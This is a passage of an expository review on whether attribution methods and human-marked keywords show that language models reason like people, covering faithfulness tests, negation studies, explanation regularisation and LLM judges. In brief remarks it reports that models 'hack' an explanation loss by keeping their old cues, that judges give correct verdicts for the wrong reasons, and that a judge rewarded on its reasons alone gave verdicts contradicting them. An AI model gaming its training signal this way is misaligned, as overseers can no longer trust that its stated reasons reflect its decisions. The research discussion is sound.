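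One way to avoid this circularity is to test an attribution method on a model whose reasons are known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in the data, so that particular words revealed the label and a good method should rank them highest. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. The best method depends on the model, so a researcher can't assume the BERT result holds for a current language model.

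Attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, also have mathematical limits. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline. With a linear method, if one model's output is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sum of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer how the model behaves, including whether it relies on an irrelevant feature.

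The earlier example, "not bad", helps show why. The Shapley value of "bad" was zero because its two effects cancelled out, but a word that never affected the output would also have a value of zero. A reader couldn't tell from the scores alone whether removing "bad" would change the output, but could find out by running the model again without it. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complicated attribution methods.

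### Tests of faithfulness disagree too

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that deletion tests such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so these tests may not settle which attribution method to choose. The paper compares them with a third measure, infidelity, which is the error when attribution scores are used to predict how the output changes as parts of the input change, so lower is better.

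Their example is a constructed model with four input features, which one can think of as words. With all four words, its confidence in the label is 1.00. Removing only the first word lowers it by 0.60, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. Three explanations each give a score to every word, and their top two words go through the deletion tests:

| Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
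|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The one that ranks words 1 and 2 highest has a perfect infidelity score because its scores exactly match the drop in confidence when each of the four words is removed alone. But it comes last on sufficiency, because the model's confidence is just 0.05 when it is given only words 1 and 2, and it also comes last on comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because the words interact and each measure reflects a different part of the interaction. A constructed example proves that such reversals are possible but can't show how common they are in language models.

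Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because a highlight can be read in more than one way, and they don't conclude that one measure is right and the others wrong. A highlight could mean that the output depends on the marked words, which is what comprehensiveness measures, or that those words are enough for the output, which is what sufficiency measures. Attribution scores could also be read as predictions of how the output will change.

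The right way to read an attribution depends on its use. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, who must give the main reasons when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a lender using them to choose two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting an error in either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons.

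Researchers face the same choice when they collect human-marked keywords. Some ask people to mark just enough evidence to justify a label, and others ask them to mark all of it. If a study collects one from people and measures the other in the model, overlap could be low for that reason alone.

### Do shared words mean shared reasoning?

Even if the attributions are faithful and the model relies on the marked words, we still don't know what it does with those words.

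Take the review "The film is not good". A reader calls it negative and marks "not" and "good". Two invented models, A and B, give the following probabilities that a review is positive, depending on which words follow "The film is":

| Words | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither "not" nor an adjective | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| not good | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.30 |
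| not bad | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Model A handles negation by reversing the meaning of the word after "not". Model B only adds up word scores. "Good" scores +0.20 and "bad" scores −0.20. "Not" scores −0.25, perhaps because negative reviews use it more often. Both models correctly classify "not good" as negative.

The Shapley values for "negative" are 0.40 for "not" and −0.10 for "good" in model A, and 0.25 and −0.20 in model B. In both models, "not" ranks first by absolute value and "good" second, and the signs match. With a cutoff of two words, each model has an F1 of 1.00 against the reader's keywords, but model B would classify "not bad" as strongly negative.

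Deletion scores would have revealed this, because removing "good" lowers model A's confidence in "negative" from 0.80 to 0.60 but raises model B's from 0.55 to 0.75. An overlap score that ignores signs would miss this difference. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps, which colour each word by its importance, rely on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently. That assumption fails for negation, since the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

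#### Negation in real models

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. One negated prompt was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding the negation shifted the models' preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. But the shift was often too small to make them prefer the correct answer, which they did on 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation and only 45% to 58% of those with it. One wrong completion was that an animal that cannot fly is a bird.

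A deletion test would therefore show that "not" influences these models almost every time, and a person would mark it as a keyword too. Yet the models still get about half the answers wrong. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words commonly associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" with "amphibian". Switching off that attention raised accuracy on the negated prompts to 64–69%.

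Larger commercial models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), eight models answered questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the first question correctly, they gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, including 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The open-weight models repeated the answer more often when they were more confident of it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

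Yoon and colleagues then examined the internal processing of four open-weight models, using only cases in which the model had given an acceptable alternative. The models weakened the retrieval of "Madrid" and promoted a favoured candidate of the same type, such as "Paris". According to psychological studies the paper cites, people first retrieve the original meaning and use it to work out what to exclude. If so, a person and a model can attend to the same "not" and both answer correctly through different processes.

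It is less clear how differently models and people process negation. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". The models also suppress the original concept, but to a lesser extent. Zhou and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that people also build such a representation. The two papers used different prompts and compared the models with different theories of human negation. A claim that a model processes a word as people do therefore needs a theory of how people process it, which highlighted words don't provide.

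#### Faithful highlights that mislead

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes another way a match can mislead. In some systems, a selector picks words from the text, and a predictor chooses the label after seeing only those words. Researchers usually call these highlighted words faithful because the predictor had no other input.

The example is an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned from human marks which words to pick, and "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data. The selector could in effect classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then pass "disappointed", a word that people would accept as a reason, to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The highlight matches the human marks and was the predictor's only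 input, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the output.

The paper also tested whether highlights can carry information that no reader would notice. A separate classifier tried to predict the system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On long film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the decision in at least one system, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

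### When an accurate attribution scores low

In the opposite case, a model uses a shortcut and the attribution method reports it correctly. In the film review with "fortunately", a reader marked "interesting" and "funny". Suppose a classifier ignores both and relies on "fortunately" and "managed". A faithful method ranks those two words highest, so its F1 against the reader's words is 0. A bad method that always favours emotional adjectives picks "interesting" and "funny" and gets an F1 of 1.

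If the researcher treats overlap as a measure of quality, the bad method ranks higher because it hides the shortcut. The other method's low score is the useful result, since it correctly shows that the model doesn't use the words people would use.

Overlap therefore has to be read together with evidence of faithfulness. The possible combinations are:

| | Faithful attribution | Unfaithful attribution |
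|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | The model relies on many of the words people marked. It may use them differently. | The attribution looks convincing. The model may rely on other words. |
| **Low overlap** | The model relies largely on words people didn't mark. They may be a shortcut or good evidence that people left out. | The attribution looks unconvincing. The model may still rely on the marked words. |

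Researchers can't determine which column applies from the overlap score alone. A deletion test helps, but only for one reading of "faithful", and in practice attributions fall somewhere between the columns. Even when overlap is high and the attribution is faithful, researchers can say which words the model relied on but not that it reasoned like a person.

### Can people work out the rest?

If "not" and "good" are highlighted, a reader might guess how they fit together. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a similar kind of guess using the step-by-step text that some models write before they answer.

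Researchers took reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for simple school maths problems. To find out which sentences influenced a later one, they deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite the later sentence, with no randomness in its choice of words. If the new version had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. Then 80 people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence, four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it, and what the model wrote when that one was missing.

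On average, people chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. A background in science, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

In one text about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct answer for its source was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step.", although the obvious choice is the earlier sentence that gives the distance. Without that remark, the model went on to write what it should find first.

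This example also shows a weakness of the test. The distance was already in the problem, so deleting the remark may have changed only the order in which the model presented things. A participant thinking about where the *information* came from would have got the question wrong for a sensible reason. Accuracy also differed a lot between the two models, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. So people did pick up something about DeepSeek-R1's text, while Qwen3's tended to lead them to the wrong sentence.

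*State over Tokens* (2025) cites this experiment to argue that reasoning text can show a valid way to reach an answer without describing how the model reached it. Highlighted keywords contain even less information than full sentences, so readers have to infer more of the reasoning themselves.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much such explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the judge. It saw a passage, a question and the answer that a smaller model had given, and it had to predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Hong and Roth then added an explanation of the first answer and counted how many more predictions were exactly right:

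| Explanation given to the judge | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most important word or short phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Short justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Naming the most important word or phrase gave the judge almost no help in predicting a model's answers. This counts somewhat against the idea that a model with human-like keywords is predictable. But the test put keywords at a disadvantage, because the second question was picked at random from those about the same passage, and a word that matters for one question may not matter for another. A fairer test would change the original text slightly. Not all of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from insight into the particular model, because one model's reasoning also helped the judge predict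 other models' answers.

### The same answers with good reasons

Defenders of overlap may reply that a model has passed two tests if it gives the same answers as people and highlights the same words, and that the two results together are perhaps convincing.

If a model also gives the same answers as people, that adds only limited evidence that it reasons like them. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared several types of model on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed well between models of the same type, but much less between a linear model and one based on decision trees, even though both had learned from the same data. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers often assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If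 that were true, these differences would be due to flaws in the attribution methods. But a linear model adds up weighted features and a decision tree applies a series of tests, so the assumption seems more likely to be false.

Wang makes the general argument about language models that predict people's decisions and give reasons for them. A model might predict which of two gambles someone will take and add that the person dislikes losses. Wang separates three achievements:

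- *Decision prediction* means getting the choice right, and the evidence for it is accuracy on new cases.
- *Rationale generation* means giving a coherent and plausible reason, and the evidence is that readers or experts find it convincing.
- *Decision explanation* means identifying what actually produced the choice.

Wang argues that predicting choices and giving reasons for them is not enough to explain them. A system could predict choices from statistical patterns and have a second component write a suitable reason for each prediction. It would do well at both tasks without identifying why people made their choices. The strongest evidence in common use comes from reasoning texts that help a model predict human choices. Wang notes that even these texts may not reflect the model's own computation, which in turn may not resemble the person's.

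A similar system could pass the combined test of answers and highlights without reasoning like a person. One component would learn to predict people's labels, and another would learn which words people tend to mark. Both scores could be close to the human ceiling even if the two components were not connected.

Wang requires researchers who claim to have an explanation to say exactly what they are explaining, such as which information people attended to or which rule they followed. They also have to show that a weaker system, like the two-part one above, would fail their test, and to limit their claim to the tasks and people they studied. They only have to rule out the weaker alternatives that the study's own design leaves open, and in overlap studies a separate highlighter is an obvious one. Requiring them to rule out every alternative might disqualify most theories of human decisions, because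 psychologists can't inspect the process directly either.

### Finding shortcuts and comparing errors

Overlap is still useful because a low score can lead a researcher to a shortcut, as it did with the digit classifiers that relied on a coloured square. The attribution only has to be good enough to suggest a possible shortcut, which the researcher can then test directly. For example, if "fortunately" gets a high attribution score in a review classifier, the researcher can add the word to negative reviews and see whether the predicted labels change. The Shared Interest method sorts predictions by overlap and correctness, which helps researchers choose which texts to read first.

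Comparing human-marked keywords with model attributions can reveal a shortcut, but high overlap doesn't rule one out, because an unfaithful attribution method may have missed it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation of an error can also lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

Overlap would also be stronger evidence of human-like reasoning if people and models made the same mistakes. Different methods can produce the same correct answer, so agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of a shared method. A shared and unusual error is harder to explain unless the two have something in common. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for such errors by giving 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems. They didn't compare highlighted words, but the same approach could supplement an overlap score.

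In one problem, soup is on the stove, someone turns the stove on, and people and models both correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both often get this wrong. Across 22 combinations of problem type and question format, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the preferences of Gemma 4 12B, the model that fitted people best. Other models matched people less closely. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problems again, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the errors.

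Studdiford and Lupyan then identified neurons in the models that responded to the particular content of a problem, such as soup or a stove, and others that responded to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons reduced the models' similarity to people disproportionately more than disturbing the structure-sensitive ones. They conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on matching familiar patterns.

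The case is much stronger for the models than for people, because only the models had their neurons disturbed. People could make the same errors for a different reason, for instance by reading "turns on the stove" and assuming the soup is on it. Still, the evidence concerns how a system reaches its answers, not just which words it used. Such evidence may be harder to collect from the best models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% of the problems right, compared with 71% for people, and their answers resembled people's less because they made fewer of the same mistakes.

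## What happens when a model is trained to match human explanations?

So far, researchers have mostly used human-marked keywords to assess models trained on labels alone. They can also use the keywords in training to encourage a classifier to rely on them. This can greatly raise the overlap score for the attribution method used in training. But other attribution methods often show almost no change in the same model, so the training may have changed the explanation more than how the model reaches its label.

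### How the training works

Ordinary training minimises a classification loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Explanation regularisation adds an explanation loss, which grows as the model's attributions move away from the human marks:

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{expl}}$$

The weight *λ* sets how much the explanation loss counts.

In the earlier one-line film review, a reader marked "interesting" and "funny", so the target attribution is 0.5 for each of these words and 0 for the other ten. Suppose the model's attention is 0.4 on "funny", 0.4 on "fortunately" and 0.2 on "interesting". The errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, so the explanation loss, which is the average error over all twelve words, is about 0.067. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.96, the classification loss is −ln 0.96, or about 0.041. With *λ* = 1 the total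 loss is 0.108. With *λ* = 10 it is 0.71, nearly all of it from the explanation loss. Training adjusts the network to lower this total over many texts, and afterwards the model classifies new texts without any marks.

If the review had 120 words, the same errors would average only 0.0067, so a weight that suits short texts may be far too small for long ones. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recommends tuning *λ* for each task and dataset.

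The attribution has to be quick to compute because training needs it for every text. It also has to be differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change to the network would alter the attribution. Many researchers use the attention weights of the top layer, and some use Gradient×Input. LIME is slower because it needs many extra runs of the model for each text.

A network can lower the explanation loss in two ways, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. It can rely more on "interesting" and "funny", which is what the researcher wants, or it can change its attention weights and keep using the same information as before.

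### Do other attributions change too?

If a classifier relies more on the marked words, attribution methods not used in training should also give those words higher scores. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, using a RoBERTa-type classifier, film-review snippets (SST) and marks that Carton and colleagues had derived from phrase ratings.

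They trained some versions on top-layer attention and others on attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers. They then measured how well several attributions ranked marked words above unmarked ones. ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the whole network, served only as tests. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over 15 runs:

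| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient×Input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.590 | 0.585 |
| Sum of losses, top-layer attention | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.645 | 0.584 |
| Sum of losses, rollout | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.508 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Strict limit, top-layer attention | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.683 | 0.576 |
| Strict limit, rollout | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.879 | 0.769 |

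Training top-layer attention to match human-marked keywords more than doubled its agreement with them, but the scores for rollout, Gradient×Input and DecompX did not change. ALTI's score rose a little, perhaps because ALTI includes the top layer. When Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer separately, only the top layer matched the keywords better than before.

A model can lower the explanation loss while still relying on the same words, which has been called "hacking" the loss. Lower layers can copy the information the model needs from "fortunately" to the position of "funny", so the top layer can attend to "funny" and still use "fortunately". This happens without intent, because training finds whatever change lowers the penalty with the least harm to classification.

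Rollout is harder to train to match the marks because it covers every layer. When the researchers minimised the sum of the two losses, rollout hardly changed. The settings they had chosen classified best but left the explanation loss high. They then set a strict limit on the explanation loss, close to the lowest value the network could reach when trained on that loss alone. With this limit on rollout, every attribution in the table moved towards the marks, including the two used only as tests. This is reasonable evidence that the classifier relied more on the marked words, but its F1 on new snippets was 0.911 instead of 0.944.

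Herrewijnen and colleagues found a similar gap between attention and SHAP values for BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, on sentiment, hate speech and stance tasks. In versions whose attention matched the human marks better, the SHAP values did not match them any better. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP may be too coarse to detect a subtle change in the model, and one of their later experiments supports this.

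### Supervised attention for hate speech

Muscato and colleagues used HateXplain to compare Mathew and colleagues' original classifier with one that uses Supervised Rational Attention, the method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. Both are versions of BERT, which has 144 attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Supervised Rational Attention is applied to one head in the eighth layer. It penalises the squared difference between that head's attention and the majority marks, with a weight of 10, but only for posts labelled offensive or hateful. The same head provides the explanation for a new post.

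The second and fourth rows below are the comparison that Muscato and colleagues report. The other two come from the paper that introduced the method:

| Classifier and explanation | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on labels, attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| HateXplain baseline, attention | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
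| HateXplain baseline, LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

IoU-F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.54, while accuracy stayed at about 0.70. The supervised head therefore selects much the same words as people do, which is useful if a moderator wants highlights that look sensible.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the metric. IoU-F1 uses a threshold for a match, so modest changes in which words a model selects can shift it a lot. Token F1 rose less, from 0.41 to 0.65. On AUPRC, which uses the whole ranking, the supervised head did slightly worse than a BERT that was not trained on human marks. Mathew and colleagues had also trained the HateXplain baseline's attention on human marks, with a different loss, and its overlap was lower than that of the BERT trained on labels alone.

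Comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.417. Deleting the new highlights lowered the new classifier's confidence about as much as deleting the old highlights lowered the old classifier's. If training had made the classifier depend heavily on the marked words, one might expect a larger drop in confidence. But the two figures come from different classifiers and different sets of words, so they don't show whether the classifier came to rely more or less on any particular word.

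A sufficiency of −0.013 means that the classifier is marginally more confident when it sees only the highlighted words than when it sees the whole post. Training may have made those words more influential, but a better choice of words is enough to explain most of the improvement. Switching from attention to LIME lowers the baseline classifier's sufficiency from 0.160 to 0.004, although the classifier is unchanged and LIME's words match the human marks no better by IoU-F1.

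Sufficiency also depends on the words that aren't highlighted. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give a film-review snippet for which a model was more confident of "positive" when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented", because the rest of the sentence pushed the prediction towards "negative". They expected models to be right more often on texts whose marked words were sufficient, but they mostly found no such link, and sometimes found the opposite. The formula partly explains this, since confidence in the correct label can't fall far if it starts low. They conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects how the surrounding text affects the prediction. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that the highlighted words are strong evidence.

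In one friendly post that contained a reclaimed slur, the supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur, and the classifier still correctly labelled the post as inoffensive. The slur is an odd reason for that label, so the head has probably learned to find words that people mark in hateful posts, whatever the classifier decides. The training can change the output along with the attention. In a post that likened refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop, it raised the probability of "hate speech", the annotators' label, from 7% to 39%, though the classifier's first choice was still "offensive".

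Muscato and colleagues also retrained an older method, which first teaches a model to predict hidden human marks and then trains it on labels. A version that learned from averaged marks and labels had the same accuracy as the original and a higher IoU-F1, at 0.50 compared with 0.14. Its comprehensiveness fell from 0.48 to 0.37, so the more human-like highlights mattered less to the model's output. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not be faithful, and they leave a comparison with gradient and deletion methods to future work.

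### Training stated reasons

Language models can also learn to give the reasons that people give. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with models that act as judges. A judge reads two responses to the same request, lists its reasons and decides which is better. Developers use these verdicts to train other models, so a judge that is right for poor reasons may fail on new material. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, call a correct verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well in training to protect a different, hidden goal, but nothing in this study requires such a goal.

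Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of the human reasons that also appear in the judge's list. They took expert comments on 1,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-5 split them into separate, specific points, about four per pair. A second language model then gave each combination of a human reason *i* and a judge's reason *j* a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well they match. They call this procedure MetaJudge. It pairs the reasons one to one, in the way that gives the highest total:

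$$T_c=\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\frac{T_c}{h_c}$$

Here *π* is a set of pairs in which no reason appears twice, *T* is the highest total for comparison *c*, *h* is the number of human reasons for that comparison, and *N* is the number of comparisons.

Suppose the experts fault response A for being too long and for leaving out the product's name. A judge writes only "A ignores the instructions on length and name", which matches each human reason at 0.5. The remark can count for only one of them, so the consistency is 0.5/2, or 0.25. If the judge adds "A is over the word limit", that fully matches the first reason, and the vague remark can count for the second. The consistency is then (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. Without the one-to-one rule, a judge could score well with a single broad complaint.

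Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, requiring each to give a fixed number of reasons, such as five. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one comparison, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called "Tips", with a limit of 100. Both models correctly preferred response B. The experts had noted that A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B did not mention playing in advance. o3 listed three of these four points, while o3-mini listed none of them and instead praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

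Even the best models scored only about 0.4. How low that is depends on how many of one expert's reasons another expert would also list, and the disagreement over marked words suggests that experts may list far fewer than all of each other's reasons. The measure also gives no credit for a sound reason that the experts missed, and a reason can match theirs and still be false. *Judging the Justification* (2026) therefore scores soundness separately from coverage. In one of its examples, two explanations reach the same correct verdict, but one identifies the decisive calculation error while the other accepts the wrong figure.

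A model judge can give reasons that resemble people's but don't support its own verdict well. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, Claude Sonnet 4 covered the human reasons best, but its reasons implied its own verdict in only 70.9% of cases, compared with 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When judges reached a wrong verdict, 65.8% of their explanations still supported it, so an explanation that supports a verdict doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

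#### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models as judges by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. For the other, they multiplied this reward by the average precision of the judge's reasons, so the reward was highest when the verdict was correct and the reasons that matched the experts' came first. Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

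| Training | Rationale consistency, same kind of data | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Reward for the verdict | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Consistency rose from 25% to 37% under the combined reward but fell under the verdict reward, although both versions of the judge earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training. The judge trained on verdicts alone came to give vaguer reasons. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share was almost zero.

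The creative-writing column is a harder test because it uses a different kind of text and different annotators. The combined reward improved on the untrained model by only 1.4 percentage points there, compared with 12.1 on the familiar data. Most of its advantage over the verdict reward came from the verdict reward making the model worse. Much of what the judge learned may therefore be which points the experts in the familiar data tend to raise.

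None of these scores show that the listed reasons produced the verdict. The judge writes its reasons first, but it could already favour one response and then list points that support it. The combined reward would be the same in both cases.

### When the score is the target

A high score is good evidence that a model uses the words humans marked only if that score would be unlikely otherwise. If a model is trained on labels alone and the attribution method is reliable, a close match with human marks would be somewhat surprising unless the model used those words. After explanation regularisation, a high score on the trained attribution is expected whether or not the model uses them, and Ferreira and colleagues' classifier shows that this score can rise while other attributions stay the same. The score still shows that the model has learned to produce human-like highlights, but it is no longer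 independent evidence about how the model reaches its labels.

The same caution applies to rationale consistency after a model has trained on it. Wang and colleagues used one language model to compute the training reward and a different one for the final scoring. This makes it less likely that the trained judge had merely learned the quirks of one scorer, but they were still measuring the same quantity they had rewarded.

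Researchers can also train for faithfulness. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) uses three losses: one for the label, one for matching human marks and one based on the deletion tests. In one version, a separate language model selects the words and learns from the marks, while the classifier learns from the labels and the deletion tests. The overlap could then be perfect even if the marks taught the classifier nothing directly. The deletion loss pushes the classifier to depend on the selected words. Deletion scores on new texts remain informative after such training because they measure the classifier's actual output. But the training also optimizes for these scores, so it would be worth checking them with another way of removing words.

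#### Better transfer as evidence

Supporters of explanation regularisation argue, with good reason, that a high overlap score was never the aim. Zaidan and colleagues wanted a classifier that generalises better, and the explanation loss doesn't directly reward success on unfamiliar texts. If models trained on human marks do better on those texts, they must have learned something from the marks.

Ferreira and colleagues tested their classifiers on other collections of reviews. These are the F1 scores:

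| Training | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon film and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.912 | 0.839 |
| Sum of losses, top-layer attention | 0.931 | 0.951 | 0.919 | 0.841 |
| Strict limit, rollout | 0.896 | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.814 |
| Strict limit, Gradient×Input | 0.758 | 0.890 | 0.834 | 0.800 |

The first kind of training slightly improved transfer, mainly because fewer of the 15 runs went badly. But it had changed little in the classifier except its top-layer attention. The classifiers that relied more on the marked words transferred worse than one trained on labels alone. Across runs, how well a model's attributions matched the marks didn't predict how well it classified unfamiliar reviews. So, at least for these models, greater reliance on marked words can't explain the better transfer.

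Results also vary with the model. Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models on 14 tasks and found average gains on six to eight tasks per model, though each average came from only three runs. The clearest benefit was a 14% rise in BERT's F1 for recognising arguments on topics it hadn't seen, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The other three models didn't benefit reliably on the unfamiliar topics.

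Herrewijnen and colleagues added a control that earlier studies lacked. For each training text, they replaced the human-marked words with the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. Attention training on these random words often improved classification about as much as training on the real marks, on both familiar and unfamiliar texts. They argue that the extra loss acts as noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could fit them only by memorising individual examples. The ordinary models soon began to do so, but the models with attention training did not, whether they were trained on human marks or random words. An improvement in transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from people's reasons, unless it is larger than the improvement from random marks.

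In a second experiment, the real marks did have an advantage. The researchers took 500 film reviews and planted a shortcut in up to three quarters of them, so that sentences in positive reviews ended in exclamation marks and those in negative reviews ended in question marks. They then tested the models on reviews with the same shortcut, with ordinary punctuation and with the shortcut reversed. The table gives F1 for the largest share of altered reviews, averaged over three runs, with the loss function that had worked best for each model on ordinary reviews:

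| Model and training | Same shortcut | Ordinary punctuation | Reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random words | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human marks | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, labels only | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human marks | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

BERT did far better on reviews with ordinary punctuation when it was trained with human marks than with random words. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so drawing attention away from it can't explain the difference. The human marks must have helped BERT learn something from the words themselves. But BERT still failed almost completely when the punctuation indicated the wrong label. It had learned to use the words people marked when the shortcut was missing, but not to prefer them over the shortcut. The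 advantage of human marks was smaller or absent with some other loss functions.

SHAP did not reflect this improvement, although the models' behaviour had clearly changed. Unchanged attributions therefore do not prove that training had no effect, which somewhat weakens the case against attention training based on attributions alone.

The evidence from transfer is more encouraging for models trained to match stated reasons. Wang and colleagues compared judges that differed only in their reward. With the larger Qwen3 model, the combined reward raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and isn't swayed by style. It also raised accuracy from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning. When they used the judges to train another language model, that model scored 69.1% on creative writing if its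 judge had been trained with the combined reward, and 62.0% if its judge had been trained with the verdict reward. These tests scored verdicts or finished writing, not agreement with the experts' reasons, so a judge couldn't do well on them just by repeating points that experts often raise.

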